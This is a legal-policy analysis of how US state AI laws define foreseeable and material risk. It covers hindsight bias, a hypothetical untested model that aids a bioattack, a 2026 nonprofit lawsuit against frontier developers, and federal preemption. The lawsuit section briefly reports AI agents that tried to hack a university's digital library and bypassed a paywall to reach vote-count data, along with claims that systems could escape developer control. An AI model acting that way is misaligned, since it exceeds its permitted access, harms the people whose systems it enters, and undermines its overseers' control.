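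Public warnings are easy to find but often too general to prove much. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that Anthropic's registration statement for its planned share offering contains more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, including "existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI. After that filing, Anthropic could hardly claim it had never considered such dangers. But the filing would not prove that Anthropic knew a particular model could help with a particular weapon.

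Florida faces the same difficulty in its lawsuit against OpenAI under general consumer and nuisance law. In its complaint, the Florida Department of Legal Affairs alleges that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, acted "despite knowing the danger of ChatGPT". The alleged harms range from helping mass shooters to weakening users' thinking skills. A memo about one of these harms would not show that OpenAI knew about the others.

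### Evidence of what a company should have foreseen

To prove that a risk was foreseeable, the state can use documents the company never read. The most obvious source is research published before the company acted. Competitors' reports may be more persuasive, because they show that another business thought the risk worth testing for and could afford the test.

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act will make more evidence of foreseeability available, because large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments. If one developer reports a dangerous capability in its summary, its rivals will find it harder to argue that the same capability was unforeseeable in their own models. Confidential incident reports do not have this effect, because other developers have no right to see them. The anonymized incident summaries that California must publish from January 2027 could provide some of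 that information.

The state can also use technical standards as evidence. A large developer's framework must describe how it incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. If the framework cites a standard that recommends testing for biological risks, the developer has in effect given the state evidence that a careful company would consider those risks.

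Both sides would probably call expert witnesses to explain what careful developers were doing at the time. The developer's expert might say that a rival's model had different training data, so its test results did not apply to the developer's model. This could be a good argument against treating the risk as certain, but it is a weaker argument against testing for it, since the developer could have checked by running the same test on its own model.

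### Putting a number on materiality

A state that relies on the words "foreseeable and material risk" will also need an estimate of likelihood and severity. Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act sets a minimum probability, so experts would have to build that estimate from its parts.

Suppose the state's expert expects two serious attempts at a biological attack each year by people who use a certain model. The expert thinks there is a 10% chance that the model will supply the knowledge an attacker lacks, and then a 2.5% chance that the attack will succeed and kill 1,000 people. The yearly risk is about

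2 × 0.10 × 0.025 = 0.005

or 1 in 200, and the expected toll is 5 deaths a year. The developer's expert accepts the other figures but puts the chance that the model will supply the missing knowledge at 0.04%. The yearly risk is then 1 in 50,000, and the expected toll is 0.02 deaths.

The experts disagree only about what the model can do, which the developer could have tested. The state has the burden of proof, so the lack of a test could hurt the state's case. But a judge may be reluctant to accept a developer's reassuring guess when the developer could have tested the model instead.

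### Hindsight bias

People who know that an accident happened tend to overestimate how predictable it was. This hindsight bias is a problem for any law that asks what a reasonable company would have foreseen.

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested how hindsight affects legal judgments, using an experiment based on a real case about the Buffalo River. One group of participants watched a slide show about whether a city should hire bridge tenders for the coming winter. Another group heard the same expert testimony in a trial held after ice had destroyed the bridge, as *When A Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023) recounts. A third group saw the trial version with a caution from the judge that it is hard to judge how likely an event was once you know it happened. Participants were told to require the precaution only if the probability of a flood was above 10%.

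*When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* reports that 24% of participants who did not know about the accident said the city should hire the tenders, while 56.9% of those who knew about it said the city should have done so. About a third of participants would therefore have found the city at fault only because they knew the outcome. The judge's caution made no noticeable difference. Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, reports more promising results from a "pre-jury instruction".

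The experiment concerned an ordinary danger with a stated threshold of 10%. Jurors in a case about an AI catastrophe would have no such threshold, and the bias tends to be stronger when the outcome is more severe. Judges are prone to it too, though perhaps less than jurors.

A bad outcome can still be legitimate evidence. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, criticizes courts for deciding in a "scattershot fashion" what to do with information about outcomes. Suppose a judge initially thinks it equally likely that a model's yearly risk of causing a disaster was 1% or 0.01%. If a disaster happens in the first year, the probability that the higher figure was right rises to

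0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.0001) ≈ 99%

Foreseeability depends on what the developer could have known before the disaster. The judge has good reason to conclude that the risk was high, but a developer with no access to the judge's evidence might reasonably have believed the lower figure.

Hindsight bias matters most for the duty of care in the 2024 Colorado Act and the ban on unreasonable risk in the June 2025 RAISE text. It matters less for the duty to disclose known risks in the 2026 Colorado Act, because the state needs evidence of what the developer knew at the time. A state can avoid hindsight bias by suing before anyone is harmed, and a developer can reduce it by writing down, before release, why it considered a risk too small to justify a test.

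### A model that nobody tested

Suppose a large frontier developer releases a chat model in June. In the previous year, two rivals reported publicly that their comparable models could give amateurs expert-level help with biological weapons. The developer never tests its model for this ability. In October a user gets such help from the model and carries out an attack that kills 120 people. Assume all three texts below were in force throughout.

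The danger very probably meets California's definition of catastrophic risk. The rivals' reports make it foreseeable, and a court could find it material because the possible harm is so large and the reports suggest that the capability is real. The exclusion for public information would not apply just because the rivals' models gave the same help, since it requires a source other than a general-purpose AI model. But the existence of a catastrophic risk does not prove that the developer broke the law.

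**California.** The state's easiest claim would be that the developer broke a promise in its framework. If the developer promised to run a biological test on every new model, the state would need to show only the promise, the release date and evidence that nobody ran the test. It would not have to prove that the risk was foreseeable, that the test would have prevented the attack, or even that the model was harmful.

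If the developer promised in its framework only that senior staff would consider biological risks, and they did so briefly, this claim would fail because the developer kept its promise. The rivals' reports would not help the state, since SB 53 does not require a developer to test for every foreseeable risk. The state could argue instead that the framework had too little detail to comply with the act. That claim would depend on how much detail a court required, not on what happened in October.

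The state could also bring a claim over the developer's public statements. Suppose the developer wrote in June that it had "found no evidence" that the model could help with biological weapons. This would be literally true but misleading, because readers would assume that the developer had looked for some. Even if the executives believed the model was safe, they would struggle to show that the statement was reasonable after two rivals had reported the opposite about similar models. If the developer had said nothing about biological risks, or had admitted that it ran no test, this claim would fail because there would be no misleading statement.

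The developer would also have to report the attack within 15 days of discovering it. If it learned on November 2 that the attacker had used its model, it would have until November 17. A late report would be a violation regardless of the missing test.

**New York's bill, as passed in June 2025,** banned deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so the state could challenge the release itself. It would have to prove that the model created that risk when the developer released it. The rivals' reports would show that the danger was serious and that testing for it was practical. The developer's ignorance would be no defense. However, if the developer had skipped the test but the model was harmless, the developer would not have violated the ban.

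The claim's main weakness is that the attacker was a person, and a mass killing by one user among millions would rarely count as a "probable consequence" under the June text. The state would therefore have a stronger case if it relied on the risk in June rather than the deaths in October. If a court applied that test to the risk as well, it would probably dismiss the claim, despite the 120 deaths.

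**New York, as amended in March 2026.** The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) removes the ban, so the state could no longer challenge the release directly. Its claims would be much like California's, but those about a late report or a framework that lacks detail would be stronger, because New York sets a shorter deadline and requires more detail.

The amended act lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. Blaming the attacker would not defeat a claim that the developer skipped a promised test, because the state does not have to prove that skipping the test caused the attack. But it might lead a court to impose a smaller penalty, since the penalty depends on how severe the violation was.

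### Can injured people use these laws?

The families of the 120 victims could not sue under California's or New York's AI law. In California, only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, and New York's amended act states that it creates no private right of action. The enacted text of the 2026 Colorado Act also rules out a new private right of action, in two places.

SB 53 gives a private claim only to certain employees who suffer retaliation for reporting a danger or a violation. The employee must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. Such a lawsuit could also make internal messages about a missed risk public.

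All three laws preserve existing rights and remedies, so the families could sue for ordinary negligence. They would have to prove that the developer owed the victims a duty of care, that it was careless and that its carelessness caused the deaths. They could use the rivals' reports to show that the danger was foreseeable, and in California they could also cite the legislature's finding about biological attacks. New York copied California's finding on "due care" but left out its list of specific dangers.

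The families might also try to use a violation of the AI law to prove negligence. Under a doctrine called negligence per se, a court can treat a violation of a safety law as negligence if the law was meant to prevent that kind of accident and to protect people like the victim. In California, a violation creates a presumption of negligence, which the defendant can rebut. The plaintiff must still show that the violation caused the injury.

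The developer would argue that SB 53 is a transparency law, meant to inform the public, not to set a standard of care. The families could reply that the legislature wanted transparency because it feared attacks like this one. Their argument is reasonable if the developer skipped a promised test, because a test can directly prevent harm. They would still have to show that the test would have revealed the danger and that the developer would then have fixed or withheld the model. If the violation was a vague framework, causation would be very hard to prove, since a better-written document might not have stopped the attacker.

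In New York, the developer could add that negligence per se would in effect create the private claim that the legislature refused to create. The families could answer that negligence claims existed long before the RAISE Act, which expressly does not limit them. Colorado plaintiffs would face a further obstacle, because only the attorney general can enforce the duties to disclose known risks. A rejected job applicant would probably do better to sue under discrimination law and use the vendor's disclosures, or the lack of them, as evidence.

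California's Unfair Competition Law offers another route, because plaintiffs can often use it to sue over violations of another law that doesn't itself let them sue. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court allowed such a claim based on a federal banking law, although Congress had repealed that law's private right of action. An AI developer could argue that SB 53 is different because it mentions only the attorney general, but that restriction applies to civil penalties, and private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law seek other remedies.

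Those remedies would do little for the families. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property to sue, and can get a court order or the return of money, but not compensation for a death. The law is better suited to organizations that want to change what a company does.

### The lawsuit of November 12, 2026

Four nonprofits are now using the Unfair Competition Law in this way. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. According to *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), they want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than their most advanced ones on that date, and to stop AI systems from independently researching more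 capable AI.

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful. They are building systems that improve themselves, building AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. SB 53 prohibits none of these practices as such. The plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) describes as harm to public health and enjoyment.

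The Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs rely heavily on the executives' own warnings. They quote Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly", and Elon Musk's comment about "civilization destruction". They also cite a warning in Anthropic's securities filing that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The plaintiffs allege that the companies "know there is no reliable method to control their AI systems". CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026) summarizes the allegation as "knowingly" creating technology that poses catastrophic risks.

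Knowledge could matter to the nuisance claim. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a case about lead paint, a California appeals court required proof that manufacturers actually knew of the hazard when they promoted the paint, but accepted circumstantial evidence. The executives' warnings are good evidence that the companies take the general danger seriously, but much weaker evidence about any particular model. Amodei's 25%, for example, is an opinion about the future of AI as a whole, not an estimate of the chance that one company's model will contribute to a particular disaster.

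The plaintiffs' evidence of recent incidents is more specific. Besides the July attack on Hugging Face, they cite agents that tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. Such incidents can show that a company knew its safeguards had failed before. But to justify a complete halt, the plaintiffs need to prove something closer to the claim that the company can never make a more capable system safe, and the incidents alone do not prove that.

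Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of safety problems substantial but thinks the case for this injunction is much harder to make. He objects that the plaintiffs tend to treat incomplete understanding of AI models as an inability to control them. Aircraft and medicines also behave unpredictably at times, and governments allow them because companies can manage the risks. The comparison supports his distinction between understanding and control, but it may not help the companies much, since regulators usually require extensive testing of aircraft and medicines before anyone can sell them.

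The companies could also argue that California's legislature considered catastrophic risk and chose transparency instead of a ban, but this argument would probably not get the case dismissed. In *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that another law blocks an unfair competition claim only if it actually bars the claim or clearly permits the conduct. SB 53 does neither, and it preserves existing remedies. A judge might still hesitate to order a halt that the legislature had not chosen.

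Before the court considers any of this, the plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property. They say they had to divert resources from other planned work to address harms that the companies' models could cause (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted that staff time an organization spends responding to a practice that threatens its mission can count as such a loss. Money spent on the lawsuit itself does not count.

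An earlier private lawsuit failed at this stage. A Hawaii resident named Hunt asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company adopted safety measures. His claims included failure to warn, negligent design and public nuisance, and he relied on internal documents and statements by former safety researchers, as he explained in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. In September 2025 the court dismissed the case for lack of standing because he had not shown an injury that entitled him to sue, but it let him amend most of his claims (Midpage, *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc*, 2025). California's courts do not apply the federal standing rules, so the nonprofits may do better.

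State governments do not have to show a loss of their own in the same way, and several are seeking similar orders. Florida's suit against OpenAI includes claims of negligence, product liability and deceptive practices, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*. The state also wants an order letting OpenAI develop new models only under outside supervision. Florida requested the order in September, and Claims Journal reported in mid-November that the request was still pending. It also reported that OpenAI had since said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. In October eight other states sued OpenAI, seeking financial penalties and an order barring it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values.

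As of November 13, no court had ruled on the nonprofits' claims and none of the companies had filed a response, according to Bot Mutiny.

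## What wordings have other states chosen, and what speaks for each?

Virginia and Connecticut nearly adopted Colorado's 2024 phrase, "known or reasonably foreseeable". Texas prohibits only intentional discrimination by AI, while Illinois prohibits employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, even if they didn't know about the effect. Illinois also copied California's definition of catastrophic risk in 2026 and added a yearly audit.

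### Virginia and Connecticut

Virginia nearly followed Colorado. The Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), House Bill 2094, concerned AI systems that help make decisions about jobs, housing, health care and similar matters. Developers would have owed consumers a duty of care against known or reasonably foreseeable discriminatory harms, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Both houses passed the bill. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it on March 24, 2025, and the House sustained the veto on April 2, according to Plural (2025), a site that tracks legislation.

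In his veto statement, quoted in *Virginia Gov. Youngkin signs one AI bill, vetoes another*, Youngkin objected to an "especially onerous burden" on small firms without large legal departments. StateScoop reports that he also cited his executive order on responsible AI use. But that order covers the state's executive branch, so it would not help someone rejected by a private employer's software.

Complying with Virginia's vetoed AI bill would have cost developers nearly $30 million, according to the National Law Review's *Virginia's Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025). That total is hard to judge without knowing how many developers would have shared it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) had complained in February that nobody had properly analyzed the effect on smaller businesses, and wanted the state to rely on existing laws first.

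Consumer groups opposed the bill too. The privacy organization EPIC argued in *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) that loopholes and exemptions would have made the bill almost meaningless. Both sides objected to the bill's duties and exemptions more than to its definition of risk. If legislators had deleted "reasonably foreseeable" but kept the impact assessments, companies would still have had to pay for them.

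Many people had expected Connecticut to be the first state to regulate AI. Senator James Maroney's Senate Bill 2 would have required developers to use reasonable care from July 2025 (Connecticut General Assembly, 2024, committee text). The Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a think tank, summarized the duty as covering "known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination", the same words that Colorado enacted a few weeks later. The Senate passed the bill, but it stalled in the House when Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto (MultiState, *The Return of Connecticut's SB 2*, 2025).

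Maroney tried again in 2025 with a bill that kept the phrase but narrowed the duties. The 2024 text had treated a change to a system as substantial if it created, or "potentially" created, any new risk of discrimination. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 2* (2025), the new version counted only changes that materially increased the risk. Developers would have had to report discrimination to the attorney general only if it affected at least 1,000 consumers. The developer of the warehouse screener that passed 210 of 1,000 women would not have had to report it, because the screener rejected only 790 women.

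Despite these changes, the Senate deleted the duty of reasonable care from the bill, according to an analysis by the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research (2025). Hours before the vote in May 2025, Maroney said he had rewritten the sections on discrimination to reward companies for preventive steps instead of requiring them. He then removed the sections altogether, according to Pluribus News' *Conn. Senate passes revised AI bill*. MultiState's *Connecticut's AI Bill Sheds Major Mandates* attributes the retreat to a national shift against AI regulation. Even the shortened bill failed after Lamont again threatened a veto.

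Connecticut finally passed a law, Senate Bill 5, in 2026. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), employers must tell applicants and employees when automated technology will help make decisions about them. Developers must give employers the information they need for these notices, but they need not list known or foreseeable risks. An employer accused of discrimination cannot defend itself by blaming the software. The law keeps the idea of rewarding prevention, though, because a court may consider the quality, recency and results of any anti-bias testing, and what the employer did in response.

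The law therefore encourages testing without requiring it, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* observes. But CBIA, the state's main business association, warned of increased litigation risk in *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* (2026).

### Intent in Texas, effect in Illinois

Texas began with a bill much like Colorado's. AGORA's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2024) describes a December 2024 version that would have required companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination and assess the impact of high-risk systems. In June 2025, Governor Greg Abbott signed House Bill 149, the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, which contains neither duty. It prohibits developing or deploying an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" against a protected group.

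Under the Texas law, a disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself" to demonstrate intent, but it can support a case alongside other evidence. If a screener passes 30% of men and 21% of women, those figures alone would not prove a violation. The case would be much stronger if a manager had also written that the warehouse already employed too many women.

Texas abandoned a duty based on "known and reasonably foreseeable risks" but kept protecting people from those risks as a purpose of the law. Courts must interpret the law broadly to serve that purpose, but this could hardly turn a ban on intentional discrimination into a duty of care. The law also presumes that companies used reasonable care "as required under this chapter", although none of its prohibitions imposes a duty of reasonable care. Both passages are probably left over from a broader draft.

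Illinois House Bill 3773, enacted as *Public Act 103-0804*, has been in force since January 1, 2026. Under the act, an employer violates civil rights law if it uses AI that "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination" in hiring, promotion, discipline or other employment matters. The act does not require that the employer knew of the effect or could have foreseen it. It also bars employers from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected characteristic.

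Legislators seem to have left out a knowledge requirement deliberately. In the same section, an employer is responsible for harassment by its ordinary staff only if it "becomes aware of the conduct" and fails to correct it. Legislators could have given employers who use AI the same protection. The law does not define "discrimination" for this purpose, so an employer might still argue that a difference in pass rates does not count if the requirement that causes it is necessary for the job.

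### Catastrophic risk outside California and New York

Illinois Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, also uses "foreseeable and material risk". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the bill's definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those in California and New York. The bill made Illinois the third state to impose transparency, safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as New York's law, although some duties start a year later.

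The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* differs mainly in requiring a yearly independent audit. From 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an auditor that has no financial interest in it. The auditor may see unredacted documents and must report any material departure from the act's rules on frameworks and disclosures. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

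Illinois's audit makes a developer's promises easier to enforce, but it doesn't make them more ambitious. If a developer skips a test that it promised in its framework, the public in California might never learn of it, but a competent auditor in Illinois would ask for the test record. But if the framework promises no such test, the auditor has no clear duty to decide whether the developer overlooked a foreseeable danger.

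Only the attorney general can enforce the law. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) reports maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, the same as in New York.

Connecticut's 2026 law also uses "foreseeable and material risk", but only to protect whistleblowers at frontier developers. Its definition of that risk omits models that evade human control. Its exclusion for public information is looser and applies if people can get the information from any source other than "the foundation model" in question. Read literally, the exclusion covers dangerous instructions that a rival's chatbot also gives. The frontier laws in California and Illinois do not exclude instructions on that ground.

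### Five standards compared

The table compares the standards in these laws and bills. Its ratings are judgments about how each standard would work without an added duty to test or audit.

| Standard | Where legislators used it | Certainty for companies | Protection of the public | Cost to small firms | Incentive to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Texas HB 149 | High | Low | Low | Low |
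| Known risk | 2026 Colorado Act | High | Low to moderate | Low | Low, and sometimes negative |
| Known or reasonably foreseeable risk | 2024 Colorado Act; Virginia and Connecticut bills | Moderate | High | Moderate to high | High if the state enforces it |
| Foreseeable and material risk | California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | Low until someone defines "material" | High for disasters, low for smaller harms | Low, because most duties apply only to large developers | Depends on the duties attached |
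| Effect | Illinois HB 3773 | Clear about the result, unclear about how to avoid it | High | High | High |

An intent standard is easy to follow. A company normally knows whether it means to discriminate, so a small firm doesn't need a statistician to stay within the law, and the state doesn't punish honest mistakes. But software is often biased by accident, which an intent standard doesn't cover, and the law firm Fisher Phillips notes that Texas already prohibited intentional discrimination. Supporters can answer that an AI law doesn't need to cover accidents if general discrimination law does. That answer has been weaker since the Justice Department began arguing that the government cannot constitutionally enforce much of disparate-impact law.

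Companies can meet a known-risk standard by searching their own files, without guessing what a court will later expect of a reasonably careful company. Their customers receive warnings about real defects instead of a list of everything that might go wrong. But the standard doesn't protect people from a danger that nobody has investigated. Defenders can reply that vendors still have reason to investigate, because they may face discrimination or negligence suits. That reply is fair where victims can recognize the harm, but weaker for a hiring tool, because a rejected woman sees only her own result and may never suspect a pattern.

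"Known or reasonably foreseeable" puts the work of finding risks on the company that can do it most cheaply. If a vendor spends $30,000 testing a screener that it sells to 500 employers, the cost is $60 per customer, and it would make little sense for each employer to repeat the test. The vendor may object that it cannot predict what a judge will call foreseeable, and that a start-up has nobody to read the research. Reasonable care does allow for cost, but a company may need a lawyer to work out what is reasonable. Exemptions for small deployers, like those in Colorado's 2024 act, can reduce that expense.

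The word "material" excludes trivial risks, which could otherwise make the serious ones hard to find in a long report. But a developer that interprets "material" for itself can choose a threshold that suits its release schedule. A regulator could address this by defining the word, and the largest developers have the resources to follow a detailed definition.

The same "material" filter would be risky in a hiring law. Each rejected applicant may lose only a few thousand dollars, which a vendor could call immaterial, but if 50,000 applicants lose $2,000 each, the total is $100 million. A legislature using "material" for hiring tools would need to require companies to add up the harm to everyone affected.

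A person who loses a job to biased software suffers the same harm whether or not the employer could have foreseen it. This is the best reason for a standard based on effect, which also spares the state from proving what anyone knew. But under such a standard, an employer can break the law despite taking every sensible precaution. Illinois's rule generally covers anyone who employs even one person in the state for 20 weeks of the year, so a café that buys software to screen applicants could be liable for a defect it cannot inspect. The café could demand test results from the vendor or a promise to pay for any discrimination, or it could decide not to buy the tool. A national retailer can insist on such terms more easily, so it would be fairer to make vendors liable as well, which House Bill 3773 does not do directly.

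### Incentives to look, and to write things down

Critics of the known-risk standard say that it rewards companies for not looking. Suppose a vendor can test its screener for $30,000 and there is a 40% chance that the test will reveal bias. Disclosing and repairing the bias would cost $200,000. On average, testing costs the vendor

$30,000 + 0.40 × $200,000 = $110,000

If the law covers only known risks, a vendor that skips the test saves this money and does not violate the duty to disclose.

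Suppose instead that the law covers foreseeable risks, the state has a 25% chance of discovering any bias, and the resulting penalty and repairs would cost $1.2 million. Skipping the test now has an expected cost of

0.40 × 0.25 × $1.2 million = $120,000

Testing is slightly cheaper. But if the state has only a 10% chance of discovering the bias, the expected cost of skipping the test falls to $48,000, and the vendor again has a financial reason not to test. So a foreseeability standard encourages testing only if the state enforces it often enough or sets large enough penalties.

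The example somewhat overstates the critics' case, because some vendors have enough other reasons to test. A vendor that ignores bias may lose a private lawsuit under either standard, and its customers may refuse to buy an untested product. If it skips the test because it suspects it would find bias, the state can also argue wilful blindness. A small vendor with undemanding customers and little fear of being sued may still prefer not to test.

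Companies make the opposite complaint about foreseeability. If an engineer lists twenty ways a model might cause harm, a prosecutor can later use the list to show that the company foresaw all twenty. A cautious lawyer might tell the engineer to discuss the risks by phone instead of writing them down, and the company would then lack a record that could have helped it fix the problems.

This is a real drawback, but switching to a known-risk standard would not remove it. The engineer's list is even more dangerous to the company under that standard, because it may prove most of the state's case. Under a foreseeability standard, the state can also rely on published research and competitors' tests, so the company gains less by not recording risks. The complaint is stronger for speculative risks that outsiders have never discussed, because the company's own list may be the only evidence that anyone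 could have foreseen them.

### How drafters can answer both complaints

The most direct solution is to require a test. A legislature could order vendors of hiring software to compare pass rates by sex, race and age before the first sale and every year after that. The state would only have to prove that a vendor did not run the comparison, not what the vendor knew or should have foreseen. Suppose the state demands test records from half of all vendors and fines those without them $300,000. Skipping the test has an expected cost of $150,000, more than the $110,000 in the example above, even if the state never discovers any bias.

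Required tests work best for harms we already know how to measure. A statute that listed today's tests for dangerous biological capabilities might be out of date before it took effect, so for frontier models it would be better to let an agency update the list. Companies may also run only the tests the law requires. Drafters can reduce that risk by keeping a duty to consider other foreseeable risks.

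Protecting self-testing makes companies less afraid to discover problems. Colorado's 2024 act exempted self-testing, but gave a defense only to companies that corrected the problems they found. Texas is more generous, providing that a defendant "may not be found liable" if it discovers a violation through testing, feedback from others or certain internal reviews. This provision does not expressly require the defendant to correct the problem. Under a literal reading, a company could find illegal discrimination, keep using the system and escape liability. A court might resist that result, but a legislature could prevent it by protecting only companies that correct the problem within a fixed period, such as 60 days.

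Connecticut's rule on employment tools gives employers less protection but a better incentive to fix the problems their tests find. A court may consider how an employer responded to its test results, so acting on them promptly helps its case, while ignoring a warning hurts it. But employers cannot know in advance how much weight a court will give their testing, and a nervous employer might decide it is safer not to test.

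A presumption of reasonable care offers more certainty. Colorado's 2024 act and Connecticut's failed 2025 bill both presumed that a company had used reasonable care if it met their detailed requirements, unless the state proved otherwise. The Texas presumption does not require companies to do anything, so it gives them no reason to improve. A useful presumption would name a standard, require evidence that the company followed it in practice, and lapse if the company learned of a serious problem that the standard did not address. For small firms, the state could publish a short checklist, which would cost much less to follow than a framework written for multinational companies.

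None of these measures settles what counts as foreseeable. Drafters could do this by fixing a date and a body of knowledge. For example, a law could treat a risk as foreseeable if one of these sources had described it at least 90 days before the company released the product:

- the company's own tests or incident records;
- a public warning from a designated state or federal agency;
- published research that an independent group had confirmed.

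This resembles the rule in *Anderson*, the California asbestos case, that a manufacturer must warn of the risks scientists knew of when it sold the product. It would reduce hindsight bias, since a judge could check the date of each document. The 90 days would give developers time to respond to new research. They should have to repeat the exercise at regular intervals, because people may use a model for years after its release.

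Such a list would leave out an obvious danger that nobody had yet described in the right kind of document. The legislature could also let the state prove foreseeability in other ways, and treat the list only as a set of risks that a company must consider. This would give companies less certainty, but they would still know where to begin.

For hiring software, a foreseeability standard and a required comparison of pass rates together seem better than either standard Colorado has enacted. Comparing pass rates takes little work, and the foreseeability standard would cover less familiar problems, such as bias against people with speech impairments. For frontier models, "foreseeable and material risk" is a reasonable definition, but the duties attached to it should include some tests that developers do not choose.

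### Federal preemption

States have been making these choices while the federal government tries to stop them. President Trump's December 2025 executive order was intended to speed up AI development by preempting (overriding with federal law) or penalizing burdensome state regulation, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains. An executive order cannot preempt a state statute by itself. The administration needs an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling, and it sought a ruling when it joined x.AI's lawsuit against Colorado.

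Connecticut and Illinois passed their laws in 2026 despite the order. Pritzker said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling, the Daily Herald reported. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies sees signs of an emerging consensus on safety frameworks despite federal opposition, citing bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well as the enacted laws.

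Even Texas, whose intent standard Law360 describes as consistent with the Trump administration's approach, had prepared for a conflict with federal law. When Abbott signed the bill, six months before the executive order, he wrote that it was unclear what federal law might ultimately require. In the same statement, which accompanies the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), he instructed state agencies to protect the state's federal funding if Congress prohibits states from enforcing AI rules.

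The executive order called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard but did not specify whether it should cover known, foreseeable or material risks, so Congress would have to decide that if it wrote one. Congress could adopt the definition that California, New York and Illinois share, which the largest developers already use in California. A standard limited to known risks would be less burdensome, but it would remove a legal reason for developers to investigate the dangers they understand least.

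Illinois has planned for a federal standard. A frontier developer may comply with the state's act by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated. To qualify, the federal rules must address catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways, require equivalent or stricter incident reports, and include independent audits. A federal law that covered only known risks would probably not qualify. But Illinois can apply these conditions only while its act is enforceable, so if Congress expressly preempted the act, the state could not keep its audit requirement by declaring the federal law inadequate.

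The effect of preemption would also depend on whether Congress blocked only AI-specific laws or general laws as well. If it blocked only AI-specific laws, Texas would lose its ban on intentional discrimination by AI, even though that ban suits the administration's policy. Illinois could lose its rule on AI's effects in employment but keep its general ban on employment discrimination. Injured people could still sue for negligence, so developers would remain responsible for foreseeable harm even if no state could require them to disclose the risk beforehand.
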